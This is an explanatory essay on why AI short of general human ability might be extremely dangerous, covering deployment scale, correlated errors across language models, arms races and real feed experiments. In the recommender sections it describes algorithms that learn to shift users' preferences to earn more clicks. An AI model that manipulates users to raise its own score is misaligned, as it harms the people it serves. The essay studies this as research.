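# Why AI Might Be Extremely Dangerous Before It Matches General Human Ability

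## The two arguments and their terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people normally need intelligence to do, such as recognizing a face, choosing a chess move or writing a program. Worry about where it might lead is nearly as old as the field. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky all pointed to risks, and in 1960 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they gave it. Much of this writing concerns machines *more* capable than people, which makes it easy to reply that the danger must be a long way off because such machines are.

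Two arguments are meant to rebut that reply. The scale argument is that software of quite limited ability can do enormous damage because billions of people and processes depend on it. The race argument is that AI with general human ability could plausibly arrive within decades, and that it would be dangerous if superpowers competed to build and use it. A defender of either argument can accept that today's systems are far less capable than people. The arguments have little else in common, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the other.

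### The scale argument

The idea grew out of a short passage about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The passage discusses recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees. Russell writes that they "aren't particularly intelligent" but can affect the entire world because they directly influence billions of people.

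According to Russell, companies typically design these algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item on the screen. An algorithm can raise that probability by showing people what they already like or by changing the people themselves. Users with predictable tastes are easier to supply with things to click on, and people with extreme political views, he says, tend to be more predictable. So an algorithm that adjusts itself to get more clicks, and that deals with the same user day after day, may come to favor items that push the user toward an extreme. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the algorithm understanding politics.

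Russell then lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, which is far more than the mechanism alone can explain. He was more careful in a later interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). There he says that outsiders don't know what the algorithms have done to society because the companies keep the relevant data private, and that the claim about manipulation comes from mathematical models.

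He also had a different use for the example. A few lines further on in the book he invites the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do, and he describes the trouble with social media as "just a foretaste". Russell is reasoning from a weak system to a stronger one. The scale argument stops at the weak system and treats it as a danger in its own right. In premise form:

1. Limited systems already act on billions of people, or sit inside processes on which very many people depend.
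2. Some of these systems work toward the wrong objective, or make mistakes.
3. When many people depend on the same system, small harms can add up to a very large one, and a single fault can strike in many places at once.
4. Nobody reliably finds and corrects the fault before the harm becomes very large.
5. Therefore AI can be extremely dangerous while it falls well short of general human ability.

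A *limited system* is any AI system or algorithm that falls well short of general human ability, however good it is at particular tasks. *Deployment scale* is the number of people, decisions or processes that a system affects.

The scale argument needs the premise about wrong objectives and mistakes because reach multiplies whatever a system does, good or bad, and the premise gives a reason to expect harm. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) describe a separate argument without this premise. It holds that AI will have very large impacts, and that large impacts raise the chance of large risks. They also give a good reason to distrust it. Electricity has enormous effects on society, but hardly anyone regards power companies as a threat to human existence.

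One such reason is *misalignment*, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A feed fits this definition awkwardly, because its algorithm does what the company's engineers asked, which is to get clicks, but not what users would want for themselves (and perhaps not what the engineers would have asked for had they thought longer). Russell argues that people generally build AI this way, giving a machine a fixed objective to optimize, so that anything they forgot to include counts for nothing. The scale argument applies equally well to ordinary bugs, which aren't misalignment in this sense.

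The harm also depends on how quickly people correct a fault. Even in a system with a billion users, a fault matters little if someone spots it within hours. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell compares algorithms with medicines before they were regulated, when bad and fake preparations killed and injured hundreds of thousands of people. He says that building a system of drug regulation took about a century and that nothing close to it exists for algorithms. The comparison also gives some reason for optimism, because society survived that century and eventually learned to control medicines.

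All four premises are empirical, and researchers can investigate them now by counting a system's users, comparing its objective with what those users want, measuring its errors, and tracking how long the errors last. There is little doubt that harms can add up, but whether they do, and to how much, depends on the system, so researchers can't settle the question once for AI as a whole.

### The race argument

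The race argument developed in stages, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe contributed to most of them. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a survey in which 67.5 percent of respondents expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, a period he placed beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), answered that a catastrophe more than 25 years off is still worth preparing for, as with climate change. They also recalled Lord Rutherford, who on September 11, 1933 dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A single case can't show how likely a breakthrough is, but it is a reason not to rely on an expert who says one will never happen. The article contains nothing about rivalry between states, so it supplies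 only the half of the argument that concerns timing.

Dafoe added the other half in a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. He said that AI better than people in strategically relevant domains was likely within several decades, and that countries as well as companies might race to build it. He conjectured that making a powerful AI system share human values might be fairly easy if its builders had time to test it thoroughly, as drug companies do in trials, but almost impossible if a race left them too little time.

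The fullest version followed a year later. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, reports that AI experts gave roughly a 10 percent chance within one decade, and 25 percent within two, of AI that could transform wealth or power as much as the nuclear revolution or even the industrial one. (He adds that the experts had no known skill at forecasting.) He names four sources of catastrophe:

- totalitarian rule that nobody can dislodge;
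- war between great powers, possibly nuclear;
- superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values, a risk he thinks much greater if labs and countries are racing;
- a gradual loss of values, as competitors keep trading what they care about for power.

Others have since taken up the theme. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list the AI race, including a military arms race, as one of their own four sources of risk. Dafoe (2022) counts security competition between great powers among the hardest dynamics to govern. Barnett and Scher (2025) use the strongest wording. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they believe that the default course has a high likelihood of catastrophe, whereas Dafoe's agenda opens with a disclaimer that its focus on extreme risks doesn't necessarily mean they are probable.

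With the steps laid out separately, the argument runs:

1. AI with general human ability could plausibly arrive within decades.
2. Such AI would bring large military or economic advantages to whoever had it first, or governments would believe that it would.
3. If so, great powers will compete to build and use it, and each will cut precautions for fear that another finishes first.
4. If they do, misaligned systems become more likely, and so does war between the competitors.
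5. No agreement or institution stops this in time.
6. Therefore AI with general human ability would be extremely dangerous, and the danger could arrive within decades.

The timing premise is a forecast, and evidence about the pace of progress bears on it directly. The premise about institutions is a forecast about governments, listed separately because Dafoe thinks the right institutions could radically reduce these risks and plausibly eliminate them. The steps in between are conditional. In his wording, if people expect advanced AI to bring strategic military or economic benefits, then an international race could plausibly emerge. Nobody can yet observe great powers that have AI with general human ability, so support for these steps has to come from models, past arms races and how states behave with weaker systems. Grace and Young also note that it isn't clear in which direction AI would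 push the world's many competitive situations.

A line of arithmetic shows how the pieces depend on one another. Let *a* be the probability that such AI arrives within some period, *r* the probability of a race if it does, and *c* the probability of a catastrophe given its arrival: *c*₁ with a race and *c*₀ without one. If racing leaves the arrival date alone, the risk that it adds is

*a* × *r* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀).

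If *a* is 25 percent, the old survey figure, racing can add at most 25 percentage points of risk over those two decades, whatever values the other terms take. It adds no risk if *c*₁ equals *c*₀, meaning that careful builders would have disasters just as often as hurried ones.

This limit does not apply when a government attacks because it *expects* a rival to build decisive AI, since it might attack even if that expectation is wrong. Dafoe similarly argues that the mere perception of military potential could set off a massively funded race. In this case, the second premise can support the conclusion even if the first is false.

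### What the word "intelligence" runs together

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that performs at human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. (European Union law uses the similar phrase "general-purpose AI model" for something different, models that already exist.) Researchers' more exact definitions of AGI differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and assesses them with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), full AGI must also work autonomously, without needing help or oversight. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, and favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

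Defenders of either argument concede that current systems fall far short of AGI, but in late 2026 researchers dispute that concession. They disagree partly about definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems researchers tested against the well-educated-adult standard in 2025 fail it because their abilities are jagged, with great knowledge but weak long-term memory. That result applies only to that definition and those systems.

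For judging danger, though, AGI may be the wrong thing to look at. Russell's own usage shows the problem. He defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. By that standard a feed that gets its clicks from billions of people is doing rather well, yet he calls it not particularly intelligent. He must have something else in mind the second time, presumably how narrow the thing is. At least five properties hide in the word, or travel with it:

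- *Skill* is how well a system does a given task.
- *Generality* is how many different tasks it can do.
- *Autonomy* is how much it does without a person approving each step.
- *Access* is what it can touch that matters, such as money, machinery, weapons or people's attention.
- *Deployment scale*, again, is how many people, decisions or processes it affects.

Four familiar kinds of software show how loosely these go together.

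| System | Skill | Generality | Autonomy | Access | Deployment scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Enough for two simple rules | None | Full, within those rules | One heater | One building |
| Chess program | Far above any human | None | Picks moves in a game | A chessboard | Many players, one game at a time |
| Video feed | Good at predicting clicks | Very little | Picks items with no human review | What people watch | Up to billions of people |
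| Coding agent (AI that writes and runs programs) | High on many tasks, uneven | Broad, within computer work | Many steps between human checks | Files, servers, passwords | One user, or every firm that buys it |

The chess program is the most skilled system in the table and the least dangerous, except perhaps for the thermostat. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) gives an even plainer example, a calculator, which is better than every human at sums but doesn't dominate anyone. Russell uses the thermostat in the interview as his example of a very simple agent. If its two rules were wired to the cooling system of a chemical plant, a faulty sensor could kill people, because the software would have more access even though it was no cleverer. The video feed is worrying almost entirely because of its deployment scale. The coding agent is worrying because it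 combines autonomy with access, since one wrong command on a critical server can be enough to cause harm even if only one company uses the product.

So a system's danger need not track how general it is. Generality can still add to the danger, because it tends to bring the other properties with it. If a system can do most office work, people will want to put it in most offices, give it the passwords it needs, and let it work without someone watching every step.

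The race argument also depends less on generality than its usual wording suggests. Dafoe defines "advanced AI" as systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, and deliberately leaves open whether they are general. His list of strategic domains includes cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis and AI research itself. A country far ahead in just one of these might frighten its rivals enough to start a race.

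### How bad is "extremely dangerous"?

People use the phrase for outcomes that differ enormously in size. A *large harm* is serious damage to very many people that society absorbs and eventually repairs, such as the toll of unregulated medicines. A *catastrophe*, in the sense Hendrycks and his co-authors use, has devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. They put the deaths from the Black Death at 200 million, equivalent to four billion today. Humanity recovered from that. An *existential catastrophe* is one from which humanity never recovers. Extinction is the obvious case, but a permanent dystopia or a permanent loss of control over the future would also qualify. An overview of AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as extinction or other destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

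The premises of the scale argument most easily support the conclusion that AI could cause large harm. "Extremely dangerous" should mean at least catastrophic, which requires either a very large number of small harms or a shared fault that hits something vital in many places at once. To reach an *existential* catastrophe, the argument also needs the premise that the damage destroys society's ability to recover. Russell's passage doesn't include this premise, although he does claim that feeds have weakened democracies, which are part of how societies correct their mistakes.

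In the race argument, the severity of the outcome depends on how the race causes harm. War between great powers would be a catastrophe, but whether humanity could recover from a nuclear war is a separate question. Misalignment could lead more directly to permanent harm, because a broadly superhuman system that people could no longer correct might stay in control forever. Dafoe connects this risk with human extinction "or other permanent loss in value". Using the race argument to warn of existential catastrophe therefore relies mostly on misalignment, and requires systems much more capable than a clever weapon or a fast hacking tool.

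In the 2017 talk, Dafoe explains why many people in his field think the difference between four billion deaths and extinction matters. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lived a century, there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives, and extinction would prevent all of them. He offers the figure as an aid to thinking and asks the audience not to take it too seriously. The conclusion also depends on giving weight to people who don't exist yet. Someone who counts only people alive now would regard the death of everyone as about twice as bad as the death of half. For that person, either argument could justify a great deal of alarm without establishing a risk of extinction.

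## How small error rates add up across many uses

When the scale argument says that small harms can add up, it relies on a multiplication:

expected harm = *N* × *h* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of uses, *h* is the share of uses that cause harm, and *s* is the average harm per case. If a tool gave a dangerous answer once in a million uses, a single user would have little reason to worry, but at a billion uses a day the tool would give a thousand such answers daily.

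ChatGPT has so many users that even a small percentage of them is a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the total at roughly 800 million users a week, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

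Those are people in distress who use ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. The figure gives a value of *N* for one very sensitive kind of use, but no value of *h*. To take an invented rate, if the conversation left one in a thousand of them worse off, that would be 1,200 people a week. OpenAI reports that in tests on self-harm and suicide, the newer model's replies fell short of the company's guidelines 9 percent of the time. It chose those test conversations because they were hard, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, and not every reply that breaks a guideline hurts someone.

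Even the 1.2 million figure is uncertain, because a good detector can still raise many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would account for about 800,000 people, two thirds of the total. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

### Why it matters whether errors come together

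Expected harm is an average, so it's the same whether a thousand errors are scattered over a year or all happen in one morning. We need the variance to tell these cases apart, because it measures how much the number of errors tends to differ from its average.

Suppose there are *N* decisions, each with probability *p* of going wrong. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. It is 0 if the decisions go wrong independently, and 1 if they all go wrong together or not at all. The variance of the number of errors is then

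*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent errors, and the bracket is the factor by which correlation increases it. Even a tiny *ρ* has a big effect once *N* is large, because each decision has *N* − 1 others that might go wrong along with it.

In a million decisions with an error rate of 0.1 percent, we should expect 1,000 errors whatever *ρ* is. But the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and roughly how far the count typically falls from 1,000) depends on *ρ*. The last column below describes the simplest pattern that would produce each standard deviation over many batches of a million decisions.

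| *ρ* | Standard deviation | A pattern that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | Every batch has close to 1,000 errors |
| 0.0001 | 318 | Ten batches in 11 have about 1,100 errors, and the other has none |
| 0.01 | 3,160 | One batch in 11 has about 11,000 errors, and the rest have none |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | One batch in 101 has about 101,000 errors, and the rest have none |
| 1 | 31,600 | One batch in 1,000 is wrong from start to finish |

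Independent errors average out as *N* grows, which is why insurers want many customers. But if errors are correlated, with *ρ* at 0.01 and this error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors stays at about three times the average however many decisions we add.

If each error does the same damage regardless of the others, correlation doesn't change the total damage over many batches. It matters when people can cope with scattered errors but not with a cluster. A hospital whose computers fail can send its patients to the next hospital, unless the same software has failed there too. If the people who clean up after mistakes can handle 5,000 errors per batch, independent errors would essentially never reach that number, while in the table's pattern for *ρ* = 0.01 they would reach it in one batch out of 11. So for anyone worried about catastrophe rather than a steady toll, the correlation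 can matter more than the error rate.

A software failure from outside AI shows what a *ρ* close to 1 looks like. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Updates like this one hardly ever fail, but this one failed almost everywhere it went because the machines all ran the same code on the same file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines was still canceling flights days later. The harm was large, though nowhere near a catastrophe.

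*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the same possibility for AI: if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated. The paper includes no measurements, but other researchers have some.

### Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

CrowdStrike's customers all used one product. AI buyers can choose among dozens, and that variety would be good protection if the products failed in different cases.

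Research on this goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which defines *algorithmic monoculture* as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. The paper shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks down. Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own staff would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

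Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, there is always an algorithm that ranks candidates better than the staff do, but leaves the two firms with worse hires in total if both use it than if neither does. Both firms will still rationally adopt it. The result doesn't hold for every better algorithm, since one that ranked the candidates perfectly would improve the hires.

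Algorithmic monoculture, where many firms use the same algorithm, seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in hiring markets of the kind that *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared system can pool several algorithms, and that in simulations this did better than having each firm use its own. But pooling works well only if the algorithms make different mistakes. Researchers can measure whether they do.

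An early study, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If three lenders each misjudge 10 percent of applicants, all three would misjudge the same applicant 0.1 percent of the time by chance. A higher rate means the failures overlap more than chance would explain. The team trained simple models on loan and census records, sometimes giving every model the same training examples and sometimes giving each its own. Sharing examples generally increased the overlap, though not in every run. The models' average error rates barely differed between the two setups, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase.

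The team then tried sharing a large pretrained model, with mixed results. On photographs of faces, classifiers built on the same pretrained model overlapped less in their failures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Building classifiers from shared parts therefore doesn't always make their failures overlap more.

Those were small systems. The evidence of shared mistakes is stronger for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 percent and about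 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The same team simulated a job market using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm had a randomly chosen language model rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation about 20 percent got none, though some may have been poor candidates whom every firm should turn down. But when each firm could hire just one person, the applicants who found jobs did best if all the firms used the same model, because the favored applicants got many offers and could take the one they liked most. Sharing a model hurt the firms, which more often missed the best people.

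*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the variance formula to AI models that judge which of two answers is better, a job that developers increasingly give to AI. Ten judges built from five small models had an average error correlation of 0.206. With *N* at 10, the bracket in the formula comes to 2.85, so the ten votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Another test used three much stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, whereas three independent judges who were each right 92 percent of the time would have reached about 98 percent.

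These are correlations between models that look at the same case. We can't take 0.56 and use it as *ρ* for a million different decisions, which may well go wrong for unrelated reasons. What the studies do tell us is how much protection a second or a tenth model gives, and so far the answer is not very much:

- On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.
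- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), teams of 30 agents made rough numerical estimates. Pooling their answers typically cut the error by 1 or 2 percent, where independent and unbiased errors would have allowed a cut of more than half.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent.

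Chen's result also exposes a weakness in relying on *ρ* at all. From the correlations between pairs of models, his statistical models predicted that everyone would fail on about 2 percent of the problems, less than half the real figure. Pairs just don't contain enough information. Imagine three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two *differ* (one right, one wrong), all three are never wrong at once. If it is wrong exactly when the first two *match*, all three are wrong a quarter of the time. Every pair looks the same in both cases. So two AI markets could have identical pairwise correlations and very different chances of everything failing together. (Chen's 17 problems are a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a universal failure.)

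The evidence is mixed. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one group of models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, while the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan, two of whom worked on the research above, question how such agreement is measured. They point out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement in the data used by Kim's team disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

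They also found that the correction can hide what it is meant to isolate. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, because any question that all the models got wrong counted as hard. With a more varied collection of models, they concluded that some monoculture was real. Hossain and colleagues tried their own correction, using the weaker judges to decide which cases were hard. The correlation among the strong judges didn't change on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

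When two models fail together, a company that buys the second to check the first gets the same wrong answer twice, whether the cause is shared training data or a hard question. The cause therefore matters little for the scale argument. It matters more when the alternative is a person, because people are also more likely to get hard questions wrong.

### Benefits, human error and central fixes

Scale also multiplies benefits. Perhaps for every distressed person a chatbot leaves worse off, it persuades a hundred others to call a crisis line. That would do more good than harm overall, and to account for this, the formula has to subtract harm from benefit.

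This reply works well against a steady toll of small harms but less well when many harms occur at once, because benefits that arrive gradually can't be saved up to offset them. A shared failure also takes the benefits away from everyone at the same time, possibly after they have let go of the people who used to do the work.

A related objection is that we should compare AI's errors with the human errors they replace. I think this objection is stronger than people who worry about monoculture tend to admit.

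Suppose that human clerks get 2 percent of those million decisions wrong, each independently of the others. They would make 20,000 errors in every batch, give or take 140. The software in the table, with *ρ* at 0.01, makes 11,000 errors in its bad batches and none in the rest, so even its bad batches have fewer errors than the clerks' batches. With *ρ* at 0.1, it still makes far fewer errors than the clerks on average, but one batch in 101 contains about five times as many errors as a typical batch from the clerks.

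So a fair comparison has to consider how correlated human errors are, as well as how often they occur. People's errors aren't independent either, since people share prejudices and read the same manuals, but they seem less correlated than those of current models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

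The remaining objection is that central control makes faults easier to fix. Retraining a million clerks takes years, whereas a company can update a chatbot for everybody at once. OpenAI estimates that one update cut the share of replies that broke its mental health guidelines by 65 to 80 percent. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 percent to 92 percent. OpenAI made these measurements itself, against its own guidelines, but outside clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o also found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies.

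Updates can also introduce faults, and a faulty update caused the CrowdStrike outage. Someone has to notice a problem before it can be fixed, which is harder when the checker is another AI model. Kim and colleagues used some language models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. And once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, its developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

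## How recommendation algorithms and chatbots change their users

If a feed gradually changes what its users want, the fault is harder to catch than a chatbot's wrong answer, which somebody can check against the right one. The changed users keep clicking, so the product is doing well by the company's own measure. Russell has this harm in mind when he says that feeds may push people toward extremes.

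### How a reward for clicks can reward changing people

A company shows a user some items, records which ones she clicks, and adjusts its algorithm to make the choices that led to clicks more likely. It does this for millions of users, many times a day. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can also raise its score by making its users easier to predict, because the engineers specified the goal but not how to reach it.

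An invented example shows how an algorithm can get more clicks by changing its user. Suppose a user clicks on a moderate article 30 percent of the time and on a partisan one 25 percent of the time, but each partisan article she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by one percentage point, up to a limit of 45 percent. An algorithm that considers only the next click will keep showing her moderate articles and get about 30 clicks in 100 visits. An algorithm that showed her partisan articles from the start would get fewer clicks at first, catch up after 11 visits, and finish with about 43.

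A recommendation algorithm can learn to promote partisan articles by trial and error, without understanding politics or intending to persuade users. During training, it shows different sequences of articles to different users. If the engineers score each sequence by its total clicks, the partisan sequences score highest, and the next adjustment makes them more common.

This mechanism needs a score that covers many visits. If engineers train an algorithm one click at a time, it gets no credit for clicks that an article makes possible next month. Training over long sequences, usually by *reinforcement learning*, does give that credit. Russell's passage is about click-through, which on its own suggests one-click training, so the mechanism fits his example less well than it fits feeds trained to keep people coming back. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing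 Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a growing trend toward training for long-term engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

One-click training doesn't fully protect users either. If the user in the example had started with a 31 percent chance of clicking on partisan articles, the short-sighted algorithm would have shown them to her from the first day and still raised that chance to 45 percent. Its only incentive would have been to show her what she was already slightly more likely to click.

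A feed's audience can also become easier to please because some users leave. If moderate users are hard to please and stop visiting, the remaining audience is more extreme on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. Someone who looks only at the platform's aggregate data can't distinguish this from persuasion.

### What the simulations tested

Krueger and his co-authors built some very simple tests to see which training methods would find a strategy of this kind. In one, an algorithm repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so cooperating is better over many rounds. But the researchers set the algorithm to count only the current round, so it should always defect. Cooperation stands for changing the users, since it gives up something now to make later rounds easier.

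With ordinary training, the algorithms behaved as intended and almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of an algorithm side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy was still trained to maximize only its current-round score, but in large populations the copies often cooperated. Those that cooperated had collected more points by the next replacement, so they were more likely to be duplicated.

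More surprisingly, Q-learning, a standard method with no such replacement, also went wrong. In three runs out of five, it ended up cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its choice in one round usually matched its choice in the round before, so cooperation tended to coincide with the points that earlier cooperation had earned. Engineers who design an algorithm to optimize only for the next click can't assume that it will behave that way.

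Krueger and colleagues also simulated a small news site, where seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, so a weak recommender might pass a safety check that a better version would fail. The researchers tried to remove the incentive to change users by rotating the algorithms among separate copies of the site, so that no algorithm stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

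Carroll's team, which included Russell, compared short-sighted and long-sighted training directly. They represented a user's tastes as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a matching list *x*, and measured what the user got from the item as

*u* · *x*,

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. After each choice the simulated users shifted their tastes a little toward whatever they expected the feed to offer, because a person who likes what is available enjoys it more. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could please them more reliably.

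The recommender with long-sighted training pushed users toward a single set of tastes, and the short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. Over ten rounds, the long-sighted system got 7.49 points of engagement per user and the short-sighted one got 5.71, so a company would prefer the first. When the researchers scored the same choices by the tastes users started with, the short-sighted system scored 1.99 and the long-sighted one scored −0.08, which means its users got nothing they would originally have valued.

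The team largely corrected this by penalizing the long-sighted system for moving users away from their starting tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score based on users' original tastes rose to 6.21. In this simulation, a company that added the penalty would lose about 30 percent of its engagement.

Both papers demonstrate how algorithms behave with simulated users, who change according to rules the researchers wrote. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a system that optimizes for the long term would act on its incentive to manipulate users. They add that nobody has yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

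### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have to change real people's feeds at random to find out how they respond. Academics working with Meta did this during the 2020 US election, in a trial of more than 20,000 people each on Facebook and Instagram, and published the results in 2023. For three months, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Participants saw a substantially different amount of political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

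Two later teams studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts up or down, without removing any, in people's feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people in the summer of 2023 to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. Some participants had already been using the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

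| Experiment | People | Length | Change to the feed | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | Algorithm off | None detectable on polarization or attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days | Hostile posts moved up or down | About 2 points cooler or warmer toward the other party, on a scale of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | Policy and news opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no effect on party identity or hostility |
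| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | None detectable on political attitudes |

The effects are modest. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. People who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favorably. For the hostile posts, Northeastern University reports a change of 2 points in only ten days, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

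The difference between switching an algorithm on and switching it off matters most for interpreting the earlier result from Meta. Gauthier and colleagues explain the lack of effect from switching off the algorithm on X by noting that people had begun to follow the conservative activists it promoted, and kept following them after it was gone. A lack of participants doesn't explain the result, because the group that switched off was about three times as large as the group that switched on. If people on other platforms also keep following the accounts an algorithm led them to, an experiment that switches it off after years of use measures only the part of its influence that is easy to reverse.

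Other explanations could also reconcile the results. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) notes that Meta took part in the earlier research and funded it, while the re-ranking study was independent. The studies also covered different platforms and years. The 24 percent of the sample who had chosen the chronological feed on X may respond to an algorithm differently from everyone else.

None of these experiments tested the mechanism Russell describes. Piccardi's team chose which posts to move, so their result shows that the order of posts can affect hostility, whatever determines that order. Gauthier's team tested X's algorithm as it was, but found a shift in one political direction and no increase in hostility between the parties. If the algorithm were making people predictable by pushing them to extremes, it should also have pushed left-wing users further left. A simpler explanation is that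 the algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media.

### What a null result over months leaves open

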